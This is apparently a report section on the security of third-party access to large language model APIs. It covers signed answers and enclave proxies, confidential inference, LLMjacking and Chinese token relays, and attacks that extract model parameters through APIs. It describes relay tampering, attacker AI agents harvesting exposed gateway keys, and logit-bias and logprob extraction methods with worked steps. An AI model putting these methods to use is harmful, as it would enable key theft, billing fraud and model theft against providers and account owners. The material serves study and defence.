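*h*₀ = H(request)

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, H(*i*, piece *i*))

Each value in the chain depends on the request and on every piece so far. If a relay drops the third piece of ten, the customer's chain no longer matches the provider's from that point on. The provider signs the final value, which lets the customer detect added, missing or reordered pieces. It can also sign some earlier values as checkpoints, so that an agent can act on the part it has verified. If a trusted proxy regroups the pieces, it has to sign a record of the change, and the customer can verify only the complete answer.

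Guan points out that a valid signature does not show that an answer is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions, or that a particular set of weights produced the answer. Sign-c also leaves ordinary prose and token counts unsigned, so a relay could still rewrite an explanation or inflate the bill.

Signatures don't hide prompts from the relay, so Luo and colleagues offer an optional layer that encrypts the message between the customer's program and the signing program. The relay can read only what it needs, such as the model's name. This layer also needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider's side has to decrypt the message.

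### What providers sign today

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, Google's Vertex AI and OpenAI in September 2026 and found that none of them gave customers a signature over the whole answer. Anthropic signs the blocks that contain Claude's reasoning, and Google attaches signatures to Gemini's reasoning and tool calls. The client returns these signatures with its next request, and the provider's API checks them. OpenAI can make tool calls follow a fixed format but does not sign them.

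These signatures let the provider check its own earlier output, but they don't help the customer. A relay can change "invoices" to "pictures" and then restore the original before the provider checks it. The signature is still valid, although the agent has already created the wrong folder.

Ansari estimates that other providers could adopt this kind of signing within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required it, but signatures that customers can check would need further specification. The work looks modest, since a provider needs one key pair and one signature per answer. Providers have mixed incentives, though, because signatures would protect people who use legitimate gateways but also make grey-market relays safer to use, which a provider trying to close those relays may not want.

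### A proxy that cannot read its own traffic

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues presented AEGIS, a proxy that needs no help from the provider. It uses the processor to show customers which program handles their text. When the machine loads a program into an enclave, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, which changes if anyone changes the program. Attestation is a statement of that measurement, signed with a key that the customer can trace to the company behind the hardware platform, which is Amazon in the AEGIS prototype.

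An attestation alone doesn't show where the customer's connection ends. A dishonest operator could run the honest program in an enclave, obtain a genuine attestation, and show it to customers who are connected to another server. AEGIS prevents this by including in the signed statement a random number that the customer has just sent and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate. The random number shows that the statement is new, and the certificate shows that the connection ends in that enclave.

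The customer also needs to know what the measured program does. The operator publishes the source code, and anyone who builds it with the same tools and settings gets the same measurement. Each release goes into a public log that the operator can't secretly edit, so giving one customer a special version would leave a record.

A request then goes through five steps:

1. A small program on the customer's machine requests the attestation and checks it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
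2. If the checks succeed, it sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
3. The enclave asks the host, the ordinary part of the machine, which account to use. The host checks the customer's credential and returns a provider credential and the name of an approved destination.
4. The enclave finds the address in its own fixed list and forwards the customer's text unchanged.
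5. It passes the answer back unchanged as it arrives, and tells the host how many tokens the exchange used.

The messages between the host and the enclave contain 18 fields, none of which can hold the customer's text or a network address. The host handles sign-in, scheduling and billing, so the operator can change accounts or prices without changing the measurement. Some earlier enclave gateways let customers check the attestation only after sending a request, by which time a dishonest gateway would already have the prompt.

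Xie and colleagues tried the four attacks that Liu and colleagues had described. All four succeeded against an ordinary proxy but failed against AEGIS, because the host had no readable text to alter or copy. AEGIS also blocked the researchers' attempts to have the host specify an unapproved destination and to switch the certificate after the check.

The guarantee depends on what the enclave's program does, so customers need to be able to review it. The part that handles their text has 851 lines of code. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults to see whether coding agents would find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. One of the two Codex missed concerned where traffic is sent, which is central to the design. The result is encouraging,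 but ten faults are too few to establish a success rate, and someone hiding a back door would try to make it harder to spot.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same proxy without an enclave, so the enclave accounted for 2 milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, because the machine has to encrypt all the data and copy it into and out of the enclave. Model calls in the tests took about a second, so the delay would matter mainly for large uploads such as images.

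### What the operator can still see and choose

The host still sees the length and timing of each message, the account, the provider and the token count. The research on encrypted traffic showed that lengths and timings can reveal a conversation's topic or even its text. A proxy's operator can exploit them better than someone on the same Wi-Fi, because the operator sees every customer's traffic and can train a classifier on its own conversations. When the enclave repackages the answer, it removes any padding the provider added to its encrypted messages. The enclave could add padding that the operator can't switch off, but AEGIS does not yet do so.

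The host also chooses which provider account pays for a request and could use a stolen one, so a relay might protect its customers' text while reselling access illegally. The host can't secretly swap the model, because the model's name is in the text that the enclave forwards unchanged. But AEGIS protects the text only until it reaches the next company, and the prototype's destinations include OpenRouter, which is itself a proxy.

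Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware is secure and the provider is honest. But enclaves have had serious flaws. In 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. Other attacks, known as side channels, infer secrets from signs such as memory use or power consumption, and AEGIS does not defend against these. It also does not defend against a provider that alters its own answers, and a signature would not expose the change because the provider could sign the altered version.

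The host could also overcharge, because AEGIS leaves billing to it. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, put more of these decisions inside the enclave. With each request, the customer sends a contract that lists acceptable models, prices and conditions for using a backup. For example, the contract may allow a backup only after the main model times out. The enclave follows the contract and signs a record of the route and the expected charge:

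charge = [*p*in(*n*in − *n*cached) + *p*cached*n*cached + *p*out*n*out] / 1,000,000

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the price per million. Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens, at prices of $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $20 for output. The charge is then $0.024, which the customer can compare with the bill, but the token counts still come from the provider. The prototype has completed only 30 live requests. Customers also have more code to review because the enclave does more.

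| | Provider-signed answers (sign-c) | Proxy in an enclave (AEGIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it | The provider | The proxy's operator |
| Altered tool calls | The customer's program rejects them | The operator can't make them |
| Altered prose | Not detected | The operator can't make it |
| Copied secrets | Possible without the optional encryption | The operator can't read them |
| Several relays in a row | Works across all of them | Protects only the stage with the enclave |
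| Median delay | About 3 ms | About 6 ms |

Signatures suit a customer who worries about altered commands and doesn't know how many relays are involved. An enclave is better for keeping text secret from a single known operator.

### Confidential inference

Neither remedy hides the text from the provider. Confidential inference runs the model itself on protected hardware, so that whoever operates the server can't read the prompts and answers. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Intel's TDX and a special mode on NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt data in memory and on the links between chips. The protection also covers the model's weights, which matters to a developer that rents another company's computers. After changes to the software and settings, protected inference ran "almost on par" with ordinary inference.

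The operator must not be able to get the text in other ways, such as from a disk. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that keeps vLLM's temporary files in memory. Its attestation covers the startup commands and attached storage as well as the software, because changing the commands or storage could expose text even if the software stayed the same.

Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. As Apple (2024) explains, the device checks the identity and configuration of a group of servers before it sends a request, and independent experts can inspect the servers' code. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists the system's five requirements:

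- **Stateless computation:** the server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical limits protect the data, so users don't have to rely on company policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the wider system.
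- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can check that the servers run the published software.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run on Google Cloud, the first time it would use another company's data centres. The Google servers use Google's Titan security chip, Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, according to CIO Dive (2026). In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the Google service was a preview that would expand over the summer, while Apple kept its own servers running. An updated security guide was due later in the year.

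Apple also uses conventional audits. Its *SOC 3* (2026) reports on Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's controls over the system that sets up the servers. Unlike an attestation, which identifies the software on a server about to receive a request, an audit covers procedures over a past period. The audit period ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

Customers of the largest model APIs could not get this protection in September 2026. Ansari found no documented confidential inference at Anthropic or OpenAI. Amazon and Google rented out protected machines but did not offer the same protection through their hosted-model APIs. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) supports that view, since it describes a serving platform that Google and Apple built together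 for Apple's use. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil and Privatemode let customers check a server before sending a prompt, but only for the models they host.

### Screening text that nobody can read

The provider can still screen prompts sent through a proxy in an enclave, because it receives readable text. Such a proxy does limit what an employer can do. AEGIS forwards everything unchanged, so it can't mask personal data or filter content. If the provider reports a suspicious request, the operator has to identify the sender from credentials, times and message lengths.

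Confidential inference creates a more serious conflict, because a provider that can't read prompts can't look for misuse unless the screening software also runs inside the protected area. A classifier there could block dangerous answers and send the provider only a short alert. If each alert gives one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, there are 32 possible alerts, so each contains at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. That is far too little to reproduce a prompt, although the category itself could still be sensitive.

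Customers would want to know what the classifier looks for, because the same software could flag political opinions as easily as malware. The provider could publish the classifier, but attackers could then practise on a copy until they found a prompt that it missed. The provider could instead have independent assessors examine it in private. Customers would then have to trust the assessors, but they would no longer be relying on the provider's word alone.

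Screening in an enclave also can't replace everything providers do with stored text. Searches across past conversations need a stored copy, which Apple's stateless design rules out. Anthropic insists on retention for its most capable models, and Ansari reports that Google's cloud, too, has a 60-day monitoring tier for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Fable.

The service could store encrypted conversations that only the enclave can open, and release them in defined circumstances. Suppose it lets staff read at most ten flagged conversations a month. The machine's operator might use a rollback attack, restoring an older copy of the saved data in which the count is still zero, and read ten more. AEGIS avoids this by storing nothing between requests. A service that keeps text would need extra protection, which would add to the code customers have to trust.

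The case for confidentiality is that stored text puts customers at risk even if the provider is honest, because thieves or dishonest employees could read it. Almost all the people affected have done nothing wrong. A provider that can't read the text can't hand it over, even under pressure.

How much confidentiality a service should offer depends partly on what its model can do. A model that summarises messages on a phone gives an attacker little help, so screening without storage seems sufficient. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, one missed campaign could do serious damage, so the provider has a good reason to keep some way of rereading suspicious text. OpenAI and Anthropic announced compromise schemes in 2026 in which customers store the text themselves but still rely on the provider's promise about its staff. If the provider's search software ran in an attested enclave, customers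 could check more of that promise.

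## How is stolen or forbidden access resold?

Some resellers steal keys and cloud accounts from companies that pay for models, then sell the use of them. Others open or buy accounts and sell access to people the provider does not serve or people who want a lower price. Both kinds of reseller need a proxy that holds many credentials, spreads customers' requests over them and counts what each customer uses, and they often run the same open-source software.

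### From a stolen key to a monthly plan

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. Over several months that year, it detected more than 85,000 requests that attackers made to Amazon Bedrock, about 61,000 of them within three hours. By 2026, Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, was handling cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November 2026, is based on these cases.

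The attackers started with a stolen API key, cloud credential or signed-in session. They then gave themselves wider permissions and switched on model services in the victim's cloud account. Several victims had never used those services, as Sugue reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026), so they had no reason to watch their cost. One attacker checked the victim's billing page during the theft to see how much it was costing.

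Attackers ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims and $1 million in total at others, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). In one case, they made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. These are the worst cases in one company's investigations, so they don't show what a typical victim loses.

Google found that some groups specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access. It calls the sellers' gateways "LLM Mixers". According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, these gateways pool stolen credentials, meter each customer's use and hide where requests come from. One service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with almost $1 million in model costs. Covering that bill would have taken nearly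 16,700 monthly payments, but the seller had to cover only its servers and the cost of getting the credentials, so it could make money with far fewer customers.

### Agents that hunt for gateways

Eleven days after Google's report, Amazon published evidence that attackers had automated the search for keys. Its security chief, CJ Moses, described campaigns run with ARTEX, an open-source program in which AI agents probe other systems for weaknesses. Between 3 October and 5 November, some of Amazon's decoy servers posed as model APIs, and the attackers' agents used these decoys as their model. An agent sends its working history with each request, so Amazon received the agents' instructions, tool results and notes.

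Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises what the notes contained. The agents searched the internet for LiteLLM, One API, New API and similar programs, took the provider keys from badly secured ones, tested them and put the working keys in a shared pool. They graded each find from 1 to 3:

- Level 1 was a lead.
- Level 2 was a key that had made a successful call.
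- Level 3 was something of measurable value, such as a balance they could spend.

They gave low priority to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because the owners or other thieves had already found them. The agents also ran on models paid for with the stolen keys, so each theft helped fund the search for more.

The notes covered hundreds of targets, but they are the attackers' own records, and not every target was necessarily breached. The attackers used ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords, unfinished installations and management pages without a login. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways. Of these, 9.6%, or nearly 290, accepted a default master key or required no login. The agents also looked for Sub2API, a program that many grey-market relays run, so resellers can have their keys stolen too.

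Once a key leaks, its owner has little time to react. The blogger hrbrmstr reports in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026) that six machines took 53 planted Amazon credentials from decoy servers over six days. The thief tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft, probably to check whether the accounts could run models. An earlier resale operation, described in Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, tested exposed services two to eight hours after public internet scans, on average.

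### The market for barred models

China's transfer stations operate more openly. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a trade on GitHub, Taobao, Twitter and Telegram whose customers include professors, students, hobbyists and company developers. In Beijing's university district, six of the roughly 30 tenants in one office building sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

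Few participants handle every step of the resale. Merchants supply accounts in bulk, while others provide payment cards and network connections. The transfer station runs the proxy, takes payment through WeChat or Alipay, and replaces accounts before or after the provider closes them. Its customers include individual developers, companies that build the access into their own products, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) examines the role of cryptocurrency in the trade.

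Qian puts the usual price at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) for use that officially costs $1, and some sellers charge a tenth of the official price or less. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists ten relays with median discounts between 94.1% and 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), or less than 2 cents per official dollar. The article gives 13 cents, apparently because it mislabels yuan as dollars.

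These are the cheapest offers on a list ranked by discount. Half of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested charged the official price or more, so some buyers evidently care more about getting access or an easier way to pay than about a low price.

### How a relay can undercut the provider

Qian and the sign-in software company Okta describe several sources of cheap access:

| Source | What the seller pays | Who bears the rest of the cost |
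|---|---|---|
| Free credit for new accounts | The cost of obtaining the account | The provider or cloud company |
| Discounts and credits for startups, companies or universities | A reduced price or nothing | The provider or cloud company |
| One subscription shared by many people | The subscription fee | The provider |
| Other customers' unused allowance | A negotiated price | The provider, which loses possible sales |
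| Accounts paid for with stolen cards | The price of the account or card | The cardholder, bank or provider |
| Stolen API keys and cloud accounts | The cost of the theft, or the thief's price | The account's owner |

If a seller pays *C* for an account that allows use worth *V* at official prices, it breaks even by charging

*C* / *V*

of the official price, ignoring its other costs. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows use that would cost $2,000 through the API. The seller can then charge 10% of the official price without losing money. To charge 2%, it would have to get $10,000 of use from the same subscription. A seller that cheap probably has free or stolen accounts, delivers less than it advertises, or makes money in some other way.

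Okta studied an English-language relay called Poison Claude, whose website explains its prices. The operators buy accounts that come with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon was offering new customers in July 2026, and charge customers 5% to 15% of the official price. A $100 credit brings in $5 to $15, so the seller profits if the account costs less than that. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users. A second relay, also with fewer than 1,000 users, said it used credits meant for startups. Anthropic gives startups between $25,000 and $100,000 each, so a single misused grant can supply a small relay for a long time.

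### Why the prompts may be worth keeping

A relay that serves coding agents can record real programming problems, the model's attempts to solve them, the test results and the customer's corrections. A developer could use these records to train another model, because they show which solutions worked. Someone else could search them for business secrets or for personal details useful in fraud or blackmail.

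Some Chinese developers told Qian that relays use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian found no proof that relays systematically sell them. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but their origin is unclear. Okta gives a similar warning about prompts but cites the same ChinaTalk article, so its warning is not independent confirmation.

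Low prices don't prove that a relay sells its logs either. Qian argues that a price of 5% or 10% requires this extra income, but free credits alone could explain Poison Claude's prices. Customers still have reason to worry, because the operator can keep their text and decide later what to do with it.

### Counting the relays

In September 2026, the security company Team Cymru reported the largest count of these relays so far. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). Of the first group, 9,456 ran sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. Sub2api can turn subscriptions into API access and bill each user separately.

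The rise to 80,000 may mean that the researchers found more of the existing relays, rather than that the market grew. The figure also counts servers rather than businesses. One company may run dozens, and Qian reports that some developers set up private relays to avoid exposing their prompts to a seller.

The project page for sub2api lists 26 commercial sponsors. Of these, 15 sell access through relays, seven sell connections through home internet addresses, and two sell AI accounts. According to SOCRadar, Mandiant has named a similar program, Claude Relay Service, as a tool of UNC5673, a threat group it tracks.

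### Testing the ratio of 58 to 1

Over eight days in late August, Team Cymru recorded more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to a cluster of 304 relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading over 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not see any prompts or answers and did not claim to know its purpose.

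Ordinary coding agents could produce the same ratio, because they resend the conversation in every round. Suppose an agent's first request contains 80 kilobytes of instructions and code, and each round adds 6 kilobytes of answers and tool results. Over *n* rounds, the average upload in kilobytes is

80 + 6(*n* − 1)/2.

Suppose also that each answer takes up 4 kilobytes, including the labels that the API adds to a stream.

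| Rounds in the session | Average upload per round | Download per round | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 KB | 4 KB | 27 to 1 |
| 50 | 227 KB | 4 KB | 57 to 1 |
| 100 | 377 KB | 4 KB | 94 to 1 |

These sizes are invented, and different ones would change the ratios, but none is unusual for a coding agent. A 50-round session would upload about 11 megabytes, so 81 gigabytes would be roughly 7,100 sessions. If the 17 relays sent this traffic over the same eight days, each handled about 52 sessions a day, which could come from a few dozen developers.

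The ratio also fits a program that sends long documents and asks for one-word labels. It fits less well with the simplest way of collecting training data, asking short questions and saving long answers, because most of that traffic would be downloads. However, someone who collected whole coding sessions as training data would produce the same ratio as someone who only wanted the code.

It may not be typical of relays, either. The 81 gigabytes are only about 0.6% of what customers uploaded to the cluster. Most of the rest may have gone to other providers, through further proxies, or to services unrelated to Claude. An investigator looking for signs of systematic collection would need to know whether the same questions recur across accounts. The providers can check this, but Team Cymru could not.

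### Who bears the harm

When someone uses a stolen key, its owner is billed. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a small team of developers in Mexico who normally paid $180 a month for Google's Gemini, until someone used a stolen key to run up $82,000 in 48 hours. The developers deleted the exposed keys and asked Google for help, but said this had not meaningfully resolved the problem. A thief's prompts also appear under the owner's account, so the owner may have to explain the misuse as well as dispute the charges.

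A relay's customers risk their privacy. Jiang reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) that China's Ministry of State Security cautioned developers in June about privacy breaches and illicit data trading at relays. Customers may also save less than they expect. If a relay keeps switching accounts, the provider can't reuse its cached work on the conversation, and the customer pays the full rate for text that would otherwise be cheaper.

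Suppose a request has 100,000 input tokens, 95,000 of which would be cached on an official account. At $5 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, the official input charge is $0.0725. A relay with no cached text that bills every token as new, at a tenth of the official price, would charge $0.05. The advertised discount is 90%, but the customer saves only 31% on this request.

The provider loses revenue and can no longer tell who is using its model. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, warns that relays mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious activity hard to pick out. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI also say that transfer stations undermine traceability. Qian points out that someone planning serious violence could use the same route as a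 student who wants help with code.

The trade also harms people who have never used these models. Qian warns that criminals can reuse the identity documents and face scans from fraudulent accounts to commit financial fraud, leaving the people whose identities were used to face the legal consequences.

### Spending caps and key scanning

A spending cap would have helped the developers in Mexico. Their losses averaged about $1,700 an hour, so a cap of $1,800, ten times their normal monthly bill, would have stopped the charges after about an hour if spending was steady. The provider would have to count spending as it happens and cut off access automatically, since an email alert may arrive while everyone is asleep. But a sudden rise in genuine customers could also trigger the cap and shut down the company's product.

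A cap has to cover the whole account rather than one key, because an intruder may be able to create more keys, as some of the attackers in Google's report tried to do. The application's credentials must not have permission to raise the cap. Google also advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security incident. That advice suits companies that don't use the service, because for them even a single request is suspicious.

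Key scanning searches public code and websites for text that looks like a credential, so that its owner or provider can disable it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns customers about exposed keys and can quarantine them, which restricts what a thief can do. After ransomware attacks in late 2024, it worked with customers to deactivate more than 30,000 exposed credentials of all kinds. Scanning works well for accidentally published keys if it finds them before a thief does, but it can't find keys that an intruder copies from a gateway's database, because those keys never appear in public.

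### Closing accounts and going to court

Qian says that the market can replace a banned account and set up a new proxy within hours. But bans can hurt a seller that pays for its accounts. Suppose a relay buys a $200 subscription and shares it among ten customers who together pay $10 a day. The relay needs 20 days to recover its money, so it loses $150 if the provider closes the account after five. The same ban costs the relay much less if it got the account through free credit or theft, so providers also need to make free credit harder to abuse and accounts harder to steal.

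Okta recommends requiring passkeys at sign-up. These sign-in credentials are tied to a device, which makes it expensive to open accounts in bulk. Okta has not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but it sells this technology, and fraudsters may have chosen services that don't require it. Stricter eligibility rules can exclude known companies and their subsidiaries, but have little effect on a buyer who never opens an account with the provider.

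Providers can also block relays' network addresses, and Team Cymru gave its list to the affected companies. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, with no more than about 11% at any one hosting company, so none could shut down most of them alone. Blocking home internet addresses is riskier because it may cut off ordinary users who have done nothing wrong. Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which carried the site's traffic. Cloudflare put a phishing warning on Poison Claude's main site, but by 16 July had declined to act against a related address.

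Legal action can target the people behind the accounts. In January 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group it called Storm-2139, which had used stolen credentials to resell access to Azure's OpenAI service. Such cases are strongest when the seller has used stolen keys, because the theft is clear and the victim is identifiable. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers who supply China. Enforcement is harder if the operators, customers and payment accounts are all in China. Transfer stations are technically illegal there too, because AI services must register with the authorities, but Qian reports that most small ones escape punishment.

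### Do bans enlarge the market?

Qian argues that every new restriction creates business for people who know how to get around it, as China's own internet controls did for VPN sellers. On this view, blocking Chinese users has moved many of them from accounts the provider could observe to relays it can't, and has given criminals a steady source of income.

The argument is convincing about why specialised relays exist, but less so about their prices. Access in China often costs a tenth of the official rate. If restrictions were the main influence on price, it should cost more than the official rate, to cover the seller's trouble and risk. Sellers are evidently saving more through credits, shared subscriptions, theft and substituted models than they spend on avoiding the restrictions. Poison Claude also advertised its discounts in English, so regional bans can't explain all the demand. Even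 if Anthropic opened its service to China, many customers would probably stay with a relay that charged 90% less.

A ban can also enlarge the illegal market while reducing total use. Suppose 100,000 people in a country would use a model if they could buy it normally. After a ban, 30,000 of them start buying access through relays and the other 70,000 give up, so use falls by 70%. The ban's success depends on who the remaining users are. If it mainly deters students and small companies, while well-funded laboratories and criminals continue through relays, the provider can no longer monitor the users it most needs to.

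No published count compares the number of users before and after Anthropic's restrictions of September 2025 or its identity checks of April 2026, so the growth of the relay trade can't settle the argument. The case for closing off cheap supply is stronger because it doesn't depend on the answer. Tighter control of free credits and faster detection of stolen keys would raise relays' costs without excluding any more legitimate customers by nationality or location.

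## Can a model be copied through its own API?

A provider can keep a model's weights secret, but customers still see its answers, which depend on those weights. Model extraction means using the answers to copy the model. Someone can try to recover the model's parameters, which are the weights and other numbers it learned in training, or train a second model to imitate its behavior. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls the first method component extraction and the second functionality extraction. Researchers have recovered all the parameters of small models but only one layer of large commercial ones, while functionality extraction works on models of any size.

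### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Like the probes that providers use in monitoring, it turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. For *d* inputs *x*, with weights *w* and a constant β, the formula is

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + β), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ)

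The model has *d* weights and one constant, so a copier has to find *d* + 1 unknown numbers. Reversing σ turns each answer into a linear equation:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w* · *x* + β

The copier chooses *x* and the service returns *p*, so only *w* and β are unknown. With *d* + 1 queries, chosen so that no equation follows from the others, the copier can solve for all of them. A model with two inputs takes three queries:

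| Inputs sent | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.622 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.924 | 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied binary logistic regression models using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the minimum price Google's prediction service then charged, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, 113 queries would have cost about six cents. The cost of copying doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a customer could copy a model for almost nothing even if it was expensive to train.

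The method also worked on small neural networks, but less efficiently. Copying one with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Even when an API defended against copying by returning only the predicted category, without a probability, Tramèr and colleagues could make copies that matched on over 99% of possible inputs, though this took up to 100 times as many queries.

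### One layer of a production model

Large language models are much harder to copy this way because they have billions of parameters in many layers, and customers can send only tokens, not arbitrary numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore attacked only the last layer.

By that stage, the model has reduced the text so far to a list of *h* numbers called the hidden state, *g*. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix *W* to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit:

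*z* = *W* *g*

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the 32,000 scores can't vary freely. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, every list of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Anyone who collected enough points could see the plane and conclude that the hidden state has two numbers.

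The attack does the same in more dimensions. The researchers collected lists of scores until each new list was a combination of earlier ones. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, this happened after 2,048 lists, matching the true size of its hidden state. The attacker can also use the lists to recover *W* *G*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes the columns of *W*.

No commercial API returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities, or logprobs, of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, to make the model use or avoid particular words. The researchers added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five next to the model's usual first choice, *R*. If *y* is a token's logprob, the natural gap between token *i* and *R* is

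*z*ᵢ − *z*ᴿ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᴿ − *B*.

For example, if the bias is 30 and the logprobs are −0.1 for token *i* and −12 for *R*, token *i*'s natural score is 18.1 below *R*'s. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one full list takes 25,000 queries. The whole attack needs millions of queries, but each can be as short as a few tokens.

| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
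|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the sizes. This was the first time anyone had extracted exact parameters from a production language model. However, the last layer is a small part of a model; in LLaMA 65B it has 262 million parameters (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which describes a similar attack, concludes that knowing the size of the hidden state does not help a competitor improve its own model.

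### What providers changed

The researchers told the providers before publishing. OpenAI then stopped logit biases from affecting the logprobs it reports, a change that users in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* date to about 4 March 2024. Google also changed its API.

These changes made the attack take more queries but did not rule it out. A customer who can still bias tokens can raise one token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias required shows how far that token's score was below the top one. The most precise version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times the 0.25 needed with logprobs.

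Removing biases altogether would block the published attacks, but customers use biases to keep answers in a required format. Adding random noise to the scores would make them less useful. Logprobs also let customers check on their provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a test that detects small changes to a model from the logprobs of a single output token, which makes regular checks cheap. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to keep offering logprobs, at least for open models and models behind the frontier, where there is little to steal. That seems sensible, because a provider gains nothing by hiding information about weights that anyone can download.

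### From one layer to a whole block

Later work explains how an attacker could determine about half the numbers in the unknown matrix *G* by fitting an ellipse to the scores. This works because most language models rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, which puts it on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, and the last layer then stretches that sphere into an ellipse.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with a million parameters and a hidden state of 64 numbers. The number of queries grows roughly with the cube of the hidden state's size, and the computing time with its sixth power. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is 64 times larger, so it would take about 262,000 (64³) times as many queries and 69 billion (64⁶) times as much computing time. They judged this infeasible for production models.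 *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) still gives the cubic figure for queries.

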